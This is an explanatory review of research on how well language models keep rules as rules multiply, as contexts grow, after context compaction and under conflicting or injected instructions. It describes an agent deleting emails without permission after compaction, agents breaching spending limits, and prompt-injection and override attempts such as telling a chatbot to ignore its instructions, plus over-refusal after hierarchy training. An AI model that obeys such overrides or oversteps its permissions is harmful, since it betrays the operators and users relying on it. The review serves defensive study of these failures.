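Each additional constraint cut the average compliance rate by about 8% of its previous value. With eight constraints, the models followed 40.7% of them on average, and followed all eight in 5.7% of prompts. The share of prompts in which a model followed every constraint fell below half at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the best model, at six for Claude Opus 4.7, at four for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at three or fewer for the other 12 models.

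Some of these figures understate what the models can do. Most models had an output limit of 4,096 tokens, which for some included their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth with that limit and second with 16,384 tokens. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at five constraints instead of three. Models also had to put their answer between tags, and when they didn't, the program scored the whole output, including any reasoning it contained. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags only 47% of the time. A company could reasonably count a missing tag as a failure to follow instructions, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can follow eight rules about an essay.

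In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested longer lists of mostly simple rules. Each prompt asked for a short essay and always included five structural rules: a word-count range, a set number of paragraphs, a given first word, a given closing sentence, and no exclamation marks. The remaining rules required or banned particular words. Each percentage in this table is the share of 160 responses in which the model kept every rule.

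| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Eliav describes this as a collapse to zero by 80 rules, although four of the 800 responses at that length were perfect. The decline is steeper than multiplication alone would produce. If Claude Sonnet 5's failures were independent, its result with ten rules would mean it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of its responses would be perfect with 40 rules, but only 24% were. This happened even though the average rule got easier, since the five structural rules, which were harder, made up half of the ten-rule list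 but only an eighth of the 40-rule list. One likely reason for the steep decline is that the model had to fit more required words into an essay of limited length.

GPT-5.5's results differed widely between these tests. It included 99% of the 5,000 required words in Arize's test, but met every constraint in fewer than half of Vasileva's seven-constraint prompts. Part of the gap is because the first figure is the share of individual rules followed, while the second is the share of prompts in which all the rules were followed. But with seven mixed constraints, GPT-5.5 also followed a much lower share of individual rules, 84%, so the kind of rule matters too.

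In Vasileva's results, compliance varied by type of rule. Averaged over all models and all numbers of constraints, responses avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time and included every word on a short required list 80% of the time. They had the right number of sentences 54% of the time and the right paragraph structure 40% of the time. Only 28% met a rule never to use the same word twice, although the average partial score on that rule was 79%, so many of the failures were near misses. As Vasileva added more constraints, compliance also fell about twice as fast for rules about the structure of the whole text as for rules about particular words.

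The shop's prompt probably contains rules of both kinds. Stating the case number resembles including a required word, and keeping replies under 100 words resembles the counting rules. The refund limit fits neither kind well, because it calls for a single decision that depends on facts about the order. How many rules an agent can handle depends on the rules and on the model, so a shop can't simply look up the number. All these tests used models available by July 2026, and if newer models improve as much as those in Arize's rerun did, thresholds like 7 or 80 rules will soon be out of date.

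### Do rules fail independently?

Vasileva argues that constraints fail nearly independently, so the chance of keeping all of them is roughly the product of the chances of keeping each one. As evidence, she measured the correlation φ between failures in 601 pairs of constraints. φ is 0 if the failures are unrelated and positive if they tend to coincide. The average was only 0.067.

Her own headline figures don't fit this claim. If a model had an independent 40.7% chance of keeping each of eight constraints, it would keep all eight in 0.08% of prompts. The observed rate of 5.7% is about 75 times higher.

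Much of this gap comes from averaging over very different models. Suppose one model keeps each of eight rules 90% of the time and another 10%. The first keeps all eight 43% of the time and the second almost never does, so the average is about 22%. Raising their average per-rule rate of 50% to the eighth power gives only 0.4%. In Vasileva's data, per-rule rates with eight rules run from 12% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80% for GPT-5.5. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power before averaging gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that.

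Weak correlations also matter more than they seem to, because eight constraints form 28 pairs. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard way to represent equally correlated events, a correlation of 0.067 between every pair raises the average over the 15 models to about 2.7%.

| Calculation for eight constraints | All eight kept |
|---|---|
| Average per-rule rate to the eighth power | 0.08% |
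| Each model's rate to the eighth power, then averaged | 1.5% |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.067 between failures | 2.7% |
| Observed by Vasileva | 5.7% |

The rest of the gap probably comes from stronger correlations that the average hides. Some constraints depend on the same feature of the text, so an essay with the wrong number of sentences will usually also fail a rule that the first letters of its five sentences spell "DREAM". φ for that pair of constraint types was 0.50. Some problems affect a whole response. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to fail many constraints at once when it left out the answer tags and to pass them all when it used them. Over the whole test, its per-rule rate was 42.1% and its all-rules rate was 39.4%, so its results were close to all-or-nothing. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the achievable prompts that they failed, and a refusal can break most of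 the rules at once. Vasileva took the median φ across models for each pair of constraints, so strong correlations in a few models barely affect her average.

Differences between prompts may also contribute. If some prompts contain mostly easy constraints and others mostly hard ones, the easy prompts will produce more responses that satisfy every constraint than expected from the average compliance rate. Mixing easy and hard constraints within each prompt has the opposite effect, because a response fails if it breaks even one hard constraint. These effects would cancel out, or nearly so, if the constraints were selected purely at random. But Vasileva had to discard about 82% of random sets of eight because their constraints were incompatible, and the remaining sets may be less evenly balanced.

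The pattern also appears within single models, where averaging over models can't explain it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 80.2% of constraints when given five. If it had kept each one independently, it would have kept all five 33% of the time. It actually kept all five at least 50% of the time, since the rate didn't fall below half until there were six constraints. For GPT-5.5 with six constraints, the rate would be 40% under independence, and the actual rate was again at least 50%.

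Multiplying the per-rule rates predicted GPT-4o's all-rules rate almost exactly in ManyIFEval, but here the same method gives predictions that are far too low. A vendor who wants to state an all-rules rate therefore has to count the responses in which the model followed every rule.

### Why does the per-rule rate fall?

The low correlations can't show whether constraints interfere with one another, though Vasileva also takes them as evidence of no interference. φ measures only whether two constraints fail in the same responses when both are present, not whether adding one makes the other harder to keep. For example, a word limit could lower the success rate of every other rule in the prompt without making their failures coincide. The average success rate per rule fell from about 72% with one constraint to 41% with eight, so something about the additional constraints made the others harder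 to keep.

One explanation is that rules about the same text make each other harder to follow, even when a writer could satisfy them all. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that, in Harada and colleagues' coding tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed a 79-character line limit 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% of the time alongside five other style rules. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 99% to 20%. The other rules included one requiring a licence notice and some governing names and documentation, all of which can affect line length.

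Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, use the term "soft conflicts" for pairs of rules that are difficult but not impossible to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words and never repeating a word. They tested five open models on a benchmark called ScaledIF, with two to ten rules per prompt. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, followed 88% of the rules when given two and 66% when given ten. Mixtral 8x7B fell from 56% to 39%.

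To measure soft conflict, Elder and colleagues gave a model each pair of rules separately and counted how often it broke at least one. They added up the results for all the pairs in a prompt and divided by the number of rules. The average score rose from 0.24 with two rules to 2.03 with ten, which they see as part of the reason for the decline. But a prompt with two rules has one pair and a prompt with ten has 45, so the score grows with the number of rules even after dividing by it. If the average pair were equally hard in both cases, the score would rise ninefold, to 2.16. The score therefore rose because longer prompts had more pairs, which were no harder on average than those in shorter prompts.

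Prompts with higher scores had lower compliance, with a correlation of −0.79 for two rules and −0.37 for ten. This doesn't prove that the rules conflicted, because a pair also gets a high score if one of its rules is difficult by itself. A developer could still use the score as a warning that a new rule may cause trouble.

Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini with rules that can't restrict each other. Each rule told the model to replace one particular word in a meaningless list with another. Accuracy still fell as rules were added. Across 2,958 requests and about 642,000 replacements, doubling the number of rules lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement by 0.43, enough to bring a rate of 99% down to about 98.5%. Some of the decline in compliance therefore comes from the model's difficulty with long lists of rules, and better-chosen rules would not remove it.

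A third of the requests also failed because the model lost its place in the text, skipping or merging lines or stopping early. This happened more often with longer texts and more frequent replacements. Once Kutomanov accounted for those, the number of rules made no difference. A developer who sees a model fail at a long task with many rules may therefore blame the rules when the length of the output is the cause.

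Kutomanov estimates that GPT-4o mini can handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of replacements correctly, or 18 to 19 rules if every word needs replacing. The higher figure applies to the easiest conditions, with short texts and infrequent replacements. Both figures come from a statistical model that adds up the estimated effect of every rule on the list, so GPT-4o mini was not observed to score exactly 95% at those list lengths. He calls the lower figure the "guaranteed" capacity because it allows for the highest density of replacements. It still permits one replacement in 20 to be wrong, so it is not the kind of guarantee a shop would need for its refund limit. GPT-4o mini is also a small, old model, so the method is probably more useful today than the numbers.

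### Order, format and placement

Putting important rules first may help protect them, but mainly in lists of intermediate length. In IFScale, Jaroslawicz and colleagues compared error rates in the first and last thirds of each list of required words. Position made almost no difference on short lists. With 150 to 200 words, models made noticeably more errors in the last third. Above 300, the difference shrank again as models dropped words throughout the list.

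Kutomanov found a similar disadvantage for late rules. GPT-4o mini applied the first eight rules about equally well, but the log-odds of success for rules 65 to 128 were about 1.05 lower than for the first rule. If the first rule had a 99% success rate, those late rules would have about 97%. Vasileva found no consistent effect from shuffling her constraints, though her lists never had more than 12. A shop with a dozen rules would therefore probably gain little from reordering them, but one with 150 may benefit from putting the refund limit near the top.

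Eliav tested whether layout matters by writing the same rules as plain text, as prose, as a table, and in markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. No format was best for every model. The per-rule rates for markdown and plain text were usually within about 2 percentage points of each other. Qwen 35B did slightly better with plain text on most lists, and 4.8 points better with 160 rules.

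Format had the largest effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 80 rules, its per-rule rate was 10.7 points lower for prose than for plain text and 15.0 points lower for a table. Many of the failed responses contained no essay, only what seemed to be a fragment of the model's internal checking of the rules. For the other four models, the differences were at most 2.5 points. A format that works well with one model may therefore fail when a company switches to another.

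Eliav also moved the rules from the system prompt to the user's message. With 160 rules, this raised the per-rule rate by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered the rate by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. The test included no competing instructions. A shop that moved its refund limit into the user's message might also weaken the limit's priority over what customers write, and a gain of a few points wouldn't justify that risk.

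With 120 or more rules, all five models had an all-rules rate of zero in every format and both positions. Eliav suggests that at around 40 rules, developers should consider dividing the work into several steps or adding a separate check instead of refining the prompt, but he didn't test whether dividing the work helps.

### Planning, correction and retries

Vasileva tested three ways to improve compliance without retraining, each on three models. One was asking the model to plan before writing, which made no consistent difference. With planning, the average per-rule compliance rate started slightly lower and fell slightly more slowly as rules were added than it did without planning under the same output limit. Two of the three models always produced the plan and the third did so 56% of the time, so missing plans do not fully explain the result.

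Asking models to check and revise their own responses raised the all-rules rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but didn't change it for Claude Opus 4.7. Vasileva attributes this to weaker models having more borderline failures to repair. The comparison is approximate because a few of the second attempts failed to produce a response.

Vasileva generated five responses to each prompt and counted a success if any of them kept every rule. This raised the all-rules rate by at most 22 to 24 points for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. If the attempts had been independent, the gain would have been 51 to 54 points. For example, a model with a 20% chance of keeping every rule in one response would have a 67% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. But if it always succeeded on a fifth of the prompts and always failed on the rest, retries would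 gain nothing. The tested models were between these two cases, as the wording of their responses varied but they often repeated the same mistakes. Revision and retries allowed the models to handle one or two more rules before the all-rules rate fell below half.

Retries also require a way to recognise a good response. Elder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite its answers five times and used the same model to choose the best version. With ten rules, this raised the per-rule compliance rate from 66% to 70%. Using a program that checked the rules exactly to choose the version raised it to 75%, so the model's errors in judging forfeited about half of the possible gain. Rewriting a draft also worked better than generating five new answers.

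For the shop, this makes retries more useful for some rules than for others. A simple program can check whether a draft email states the case number and request another draft if it doesn't. Checking whether an email contains a product recommendation is harder to automate. The program would have to check the refund limit before the agent calls the payment tool, because a retry afterwards would not bring the money back.

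## Do rules hold over long contexts and long conversations?

Most of the tests described so far put the rules and the task together in one short prompt. The shop's agent might instead read its $500 refund limit at the start of a chat and get the request for $620 an hour later, after 40 messages and a dozen order records. By then, much more text surrounds the rule, and the model has written many replies. The software may also have removed the rule from the context to make room. These changes tend to happen together but need different remedies. Better training might help a model cope with more text, but no model can apply a limit that is no longer in its context.

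### More text around the rule

Models can find a fact in a very long text fairly reliably, though not at every length they accept. Eliav wrote a program that generated a fictional reference work on 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, so no model could have learned the answers in training. He gave five models extracts of up to 128,000 tokens, and two of them extracts of up to 512,000. He then asked questions such as the name of a system's star.

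Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of these questions correctly. At 128,000, accuracy began to depend on the layout of the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 82% to 87% correctly when the facts were in markdown, prose or tables, but only 38% when they were in plain text. At 512,000, Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 67% and 87% depending on the layout, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored at least 93% with all four layouts.

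The sizes are nominal, because the same facts took about 374,000 tokens in plain text and 512,000 in tables. The lower token count may have helped Sonnet 5, which did best with plain text at the largest size, but it makes Haiku's poor result with plain text more surprising. Three quarters of Sonnet 5's incorrect answers about the longest markdown text were replies that it had insufficient information, not wrong guesses.

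Recalling a fact is also easier than obeying a rule. A recall question names what the model has to find, but a customer asking for a $620 refund doesn't mention the refund limit, so the agent has to apply the limit without a cue. As Kruthof's restatement test showed, a model can reproduce a rule on request and still break it.

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) measured rule-following directly by running Claude Code 1,650 times on programming tasks, mostly with a rule file that told it to begin every function with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, the agent wrote 1,669 functions and never included this comment, so any use of it came from the rule. Lengthening the file from 25 lines to 500 made no detectable difference to compliance, and the data were 10 to 20 times more probable if length had no effect than under the alternative McMillan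 tested. Moving the rule from the top to the bottom of a 250-line file made no detectable difference either.

Anthropic advises users to keep the main rule file under 200 lines, partly because it says models follow rules less consistently in longer files. McMillan's results don't support that threshold, at least for one simple rule. But the experiment's 500 lines probably amount to several thousand tokens, so it can't show what happens at 100,000 tokens.

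The amount of code the agent wrote seemed to matter more than the length of the file. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function. The decline was uneven, with much of it in the first three or four functions, and it appeared in only two of the three longer tasks. A steady decline at the same rate would lower compliance from 95% for the first function to about 89% for the fifteenth. McMillan had not set out to test this pattern and noticed it during the analysis. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reports a similar problem in older models that had to write very long documents. In the longest task, 100 of the 500 sections had special requirements, and no model delivered more than 40 of those correctly.

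*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found rules failing in much shorter contexts. Twelve models investigated a simulated server fault. They read a policy file with eight formatting rules at the second turn and wrote a report after 5 to 25 turns. A program then checked the report against the rules. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it included a required incident number every time. The contexts never went far beyond 35,000 tokens, a length at which Eliav's models had almost perfect recall.

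Across Gamage's trials, failures increased with the number of tokens in the context but not with the number of turns. The kind of text also mattered. Some runs included the definitions of 20 extra cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. For two models, Gamage also tested definitions of similar length that were unrelated to cloud operations. The content of the original definitions, rather than their length, accounted for 62% of the additional failures in one model and all of them in the other. Token count alone is therefore a poor guide to when a rule will fail. The model also mattered, since Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any depth.

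### Competing tasks

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found nearly the opposite when models also had to do unrelated tasks. Mittal gave three models 90 writing prompts, each with a formatting rule, and then added other tasks to the same prompts. Without added tasks, the models followed 86% to 89% of the rules. Adding a trivia question lowered compliance by 1 to 6 percentage points, and adding five maths problems lowered it by 17 to 20.

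A long prompt can't be the reason, because the prompts with five maths problems averaged only 393 tokens. The responses did get longer, from an average of 538 tokens to 1,150, so the model had to follow the rule while doing more work and with more of its own text in context.

Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the response. With one maths problem added, compliance with a rule to finish with an exact phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 17 points for each of the other two models. Compliance with bans on particular words held up well. Mittal used only six prompts for each type of rule, so the individual figures are rough, but they don't fit the idea that prohibitions are generally weaker than other rules.

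A better explanation may be how much reason the task gives the model to break the rule. A maths answer seldom needs a forbidden word, whereas bullet points suit an incident report, and most of the decline Gamage describes in detail is in compliance with the ban on bullet points. The refund limit is also a prohibition, and a customer who wants $620 is asking the model to break it. The shop would have to test that situation to know how reliably the model keeps to the limit, because results for other prohibitions could be much better or much worse.

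### More turns since the rule

Early tests of longer conversations usually added rules as the conversation went on. Kutomanov reviews two from 2024. In Multi-IF, a three-turn test in eight languages, each new turn added a rule, and the score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% to 70.7%. MMMT-IF asked questions about images over as many as 20 turns, with up to six rules in force. The share of rules that three models followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. The models had more rules to follow by the end of both tests, so neither result shows the effect of extra turns alone.

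Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *SEQUOR*. They simulated 50-turn conversations in which users asked everyday questions, and they took rules, such as a ban on pronouns, from real chats. A judge model decided whether each reply followed every rule then in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

| How the rules arrived | Average fall, 11 models | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
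|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | about 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start and two added later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

Accuracy fell substantially even when the number of rules stayed at one. The 63% figure is partly due to the scoring, because a reply had to follow one rule at the first turn and three at the last. But once all three rules were in force, models also did worse than when they had received all three at the start. Rules seem harder to follow when a user adds them one at a time than when they come in a single list.

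When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. It then usually fell faster than before. The recovery suggests that accuracy depends more on how recently the model received the rule than on how long the conversation has been.

When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest turns, so some of the decline may have come from some models losing a rule given in the first turn. This can't explain the decline when rules changed at random, because no rule in force was more than 15 turns old. The judge also failed 11.5% of replies known to be compliant, so the scores probably understate the models' reliability somewhat at every turn.

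Each turn also adds text, including the model's own replies, and Gamage's analysis suggests that this text matters more than the number of turns. Wolf and colleagues' mixture model implies that a reply that breaks a rule would make further breaches more likely. This might explain why accuracy keeps falling after the first lapse, though Canaverde and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

### When compaction removes the rule

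A long session eventually fills the context window. Agent software usually starts compaction when the window is 90% to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The software asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the conversation, and starts a new context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. A rule from the discarded conversation will be in the new context only if the summary includes it or the software loads it again from somewhere else.

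Where the rule came from therefore decides what happens to it. In its June 2026 guide, Anthropic describes how Claude Code treats each source.

| Source of the rule | After compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt, including text added at launch | Stays in the context |
| Main CLAUDE.md file | Claude Code reads it again |
| Rule files that apply everywhere | Claude Code loads them again |
| CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder | Missing until Claude reads a file in that folder |
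| Skills already in use | Claude Code reloads them up to a shared size limit, dropping the oldest first |

A skill is a set of instructions for a procedure, such as a release checklist, which loads in full only when the agent or user invokes it. If the shop kept its refund limit in a returns skill, and the agent opened that skill early and many others later, the limit would be among the first things dropped. The guide is inconsistent about rules tied to a path pattern. Its table lists rules as reloaded, but its text groups path-based rules with subfolder files, which aren't reloaded until the agent touches a matching file. Hooks run outside the context, so compaction doesn't affect them.

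A rule is least secure in an ordinary message, because the summary may be the only thing that preserves it. Salle and colleagues tested this with agents that had to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The first message forbade them to copy the original, use the internet, or base their version on the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the software explicitly prompted the models to include constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely returns. Part of the increase may reflect which models were still producing summaries at that stage, because the models differed greatly. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51.

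Real sessions show a milder but similar pattern. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints from 44 coding sessions with human users and found that 81% were kept in the next summary. (With a second judge model, the figure was about 75%.) Summaries lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from its own files, but those files may not record an instruction to stay away from something.

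A missing rule doesn't always lead to a violation. In the rebuilding task, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have started the cheating. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment prompted by a reported incident in which an agent deleted emails. The researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, the software sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

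The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). In one session, the summary also turned the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails.

In a wider test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens. The summarising methods kept 17% of them on average, far below the 81% kept in real coding sessions. One likely reason is that many of the inserted instructions had little to do with the surrounding conversation, whereas the real constraints included many descriptions of the product. The two tests also used different models. A shop can't assume that either rate would apply to its own rules.

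*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested rules more like the refund limit, including a ban on purchases above $100. Seven models never broke this rule or any of eight others while the rule was in context. After one compaction, they broke a rule in 30% of trials overall and in 43% of trials of the spending limit. Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use. Compaction led models to break arbitrary company policies, which they have no other reason to follow, much more often than rules they would tend to follow anyway, such as a ban on disclosing a customer's social security number.

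Whether an agent follows its rules can depend more on the model that writes the summary than on the agent that reads it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote them. Each combination had only 15 trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a business that switches to a cheaper model for summaries has reason to test its rules again.

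### What repeating or reloading a rule repairs

Reloading a rule works best when the rule is no longer in the context. After compaction, Chen's software copied each rule word for word into the new context, which added about 47 tokens, and violations returned to zero. There were also no violations in a larger set of 270 trials, though the true rate could still be as high as 1.4% at 95% confidence. The agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, so they had not become overcautious. Keeping the rule in a system prompt that the software preserves worked equally well, so the shop would do better to put its limit there than in a document that the agent reads once.

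Wang and colleagues had less success with restating the instruction after compaction, which reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The agent was still working from the same summary, which could describe deletion as the task, and restoring a rule doesn't undo the summary's other changes to the job. Wang and colleagues also built a program that collects users' instructions separately and attaches them to each summary. It preserved more than 90% of the instructions, and models then complied in 93% to 96% of tests. Any such program has to recognise a rule before it can save it, which is harder for a passing remark in a chat than for a line in a policy file.

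Repetition also helps when the rule is still in the context but far from the model's latest reply. In MMMT-IF, repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 points. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports that models followed instructions in a tool's description 26% of the time, and 65% of the time when the instructions were repeated. What an instruction required explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as where it appeared, so better placement won't make models follow every rule.

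Mittal put the formatting rule under a prominent heading and ended the prompt with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions above. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. But these prompts also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do and wrote shorter responses. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the reminder.

With several rules in the prompt, the same general reminder was unreliable, with effects ranging from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20. The three models' average gains were only 2 to 6 points. Each condition had 10 prompts, so chance could account for much of this range. MMMT-IF repeated the rules themselves, which may work better than a general reminder that doesn't restate them.

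How often a rule needs repeating is hard to estimate. Gamage estimates that Mistral Large 3's compliance with the bullet-point ban falls below half after about 11 turns, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 turns to 17. A fixed schedule based on that estimate could easily repeat the rule too late. The shop's software could instead repeat the refund limit whenever the agent opens a refund request, which would remove most of the delay between reading the rule and applying it. But a model can also break a rule it has just read. In Mittal's tests, models broke 11% to 14% of single formatting rules in prompts that averaged 72 tokens and contained no added task.

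## What happens when a rule conflicts with another instruction?

In most of the tests so far, nobody told the model to break the rule, but customers sometimes will. A customer who wants $620 might write that a manager has approved the payment and that the agent should disregard its limit. The agent can't follow both the shop's instruction and the customer's, so whether the limit holds depends on how much weight the model gives each.

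In a prompt injection, the conflicting instruction comes from someone outside the conversation. For example, a fraudster could hide an instruction in a product review or an order note that the agent later reads through a tool.

### One sequence, several authors

A model receives all the text in its context as a single sequence of tokens. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues explain in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that chat software inserts special tokens to mark each message as coming from the system prompt, the user, the model itself or a tool. These markers are part of the same sequence, and they can change the scores of possible next tokens, but they don't prevent less trusted text from changing those scores too.

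Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model that gives every instruction the same priority to a computer that runs every program with full access to the machine. They proposed an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority that a model learns to apply when instructions from different sources conflict. The model should still follow lower-priority instructions that are compatible with the higher ones. For example, a car-sales chatbot should switch to Spanish if a user asks, but it shouldn't comply if a user tells it to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for $1.

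Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's current order as system, developer, user, tool. System messages in this scheme come from OpenAI itself, so the shop's system prompt would count as a developer message. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the *i*-th source, counting down from the highest priority. Then at each step

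*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one response belongs to both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The shop's limit rules out every response that pays more than $500. A request for Spanish narrows the choice to the remaining responses in Spanish, but none of the remaining responses can meet a demand for $620, so that demand has no effect. Taken literally, the formula treats everything from one source as a single set, so if the customer puts both requests in one message, it discards the request for Spanish too. A sensible agent would still reply in Spanish and escalate the refund.

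OpenAI (2025) sets out the wider policy in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. For example, no user can unlock help with making a bomb, but a user who asks for a roast can override the default against abuse. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the Spec, explicit instructions take priority over implicit ones of equal rank, and after that, later instructions take priority over earlier ones.

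A rule's place in this order depends on how it enters the context. A limit in the system prompt outranks the customer's instructions. Claude Code puts the contents of a rule file in a user message, so the message's label alone doesn't give the file priority over the user's request. A limit in a policy document that the agent opens with a tool has the lowest rank. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) points out that a system prompt can delegate authority to a tool, such as a permission checker. The shop would therefore need to state in its system prompt that the agent must follow the policy document, because the document's own claim to authority should not raise its rank.

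The labels also have to be correct. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) warns that once text carries a privileged label, the model gives it more influence, whoever wrote it. A shop that pasted customers' emails into its system prompt would give those emails the same priority as its own instructions.

It can be difficult to decide whether a piece of text is an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a product's release date. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the question is information to report, but if the user wants the agent to reply to them, it is a request, and answering it may break a rule against sharing project details. A useful agent therefore can't ignore everything its tools return.

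### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible ones, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to give the same answer as it would to the whole request. For the conflicting ones, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority text, or to refuse if it could not proceed otherwise.

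Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63% compared with a model that had similar training without these examples, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of the training. Describing the hierarchy in the system prompt, without training, worked much less well. The trained model refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues wrote that it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

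Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely when they earn a reward. Each training task pairs a high-priority rule, such as a ban on revealing a PIN, with a conflicting message. An attacker model writes the message, tests it on the model being trained, and revises it based on the result. A short program then checks whether the response followed the rule. The rules are deliberately easy to follow, so a failure should reflect poor handling of the conflict rather than a hard task.

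The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. When developer and user instructions conflicted, the model followed the developer's in 95% of cases, up from 83%. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. General quality fell slightly, with the model winning 66% of comparisons against OpenAI's older o1, down from 71%.

A model can learn to protect a PIN by refusing every request that mentions one. To discourage this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusals of them as failures. When they left these requests out, robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77% to 61%. Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar shift towards refusal with system prompts.

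The hardest test used 127 paid workers, who could revise their attacks after each failure and shared a bounty for success. They broke the original model's rule in 36.2% of tasks and the trained model's in 11.7%. Having the same model also review the response reduced this to 7.1%. Individual attempts on the trained model succeeded about 0.4% of the time, but the workers made an average of 52 attempts per task. For the shop, the rate per attempt applies to a customer who tries once, while the rate per task is closer to what a persistent fraudster could achieve.

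Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained models to reason about the relationship between instructions before answering. They took 7,192 examples with rules that a program can check, and had Claude rewrite half of the user requests to conflict with the system prompt. In one example, the system prompt requires at least eight highlighted sections, and the rewritten request is for no special formatting. They rewarded the models when their answers followed the system prompt's rule.

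They tested the results on IHEval, a 2025 benchmark of conflicts among system prompts, users, conversation history and tool results. The table gives scores on its conflicting cases. The hint is a short instruction, added to the system prompt, to think about how the two prompts relate and give the system prompt priority.

| Model | Reasoning only | Reasoning and hint | After training, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
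| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

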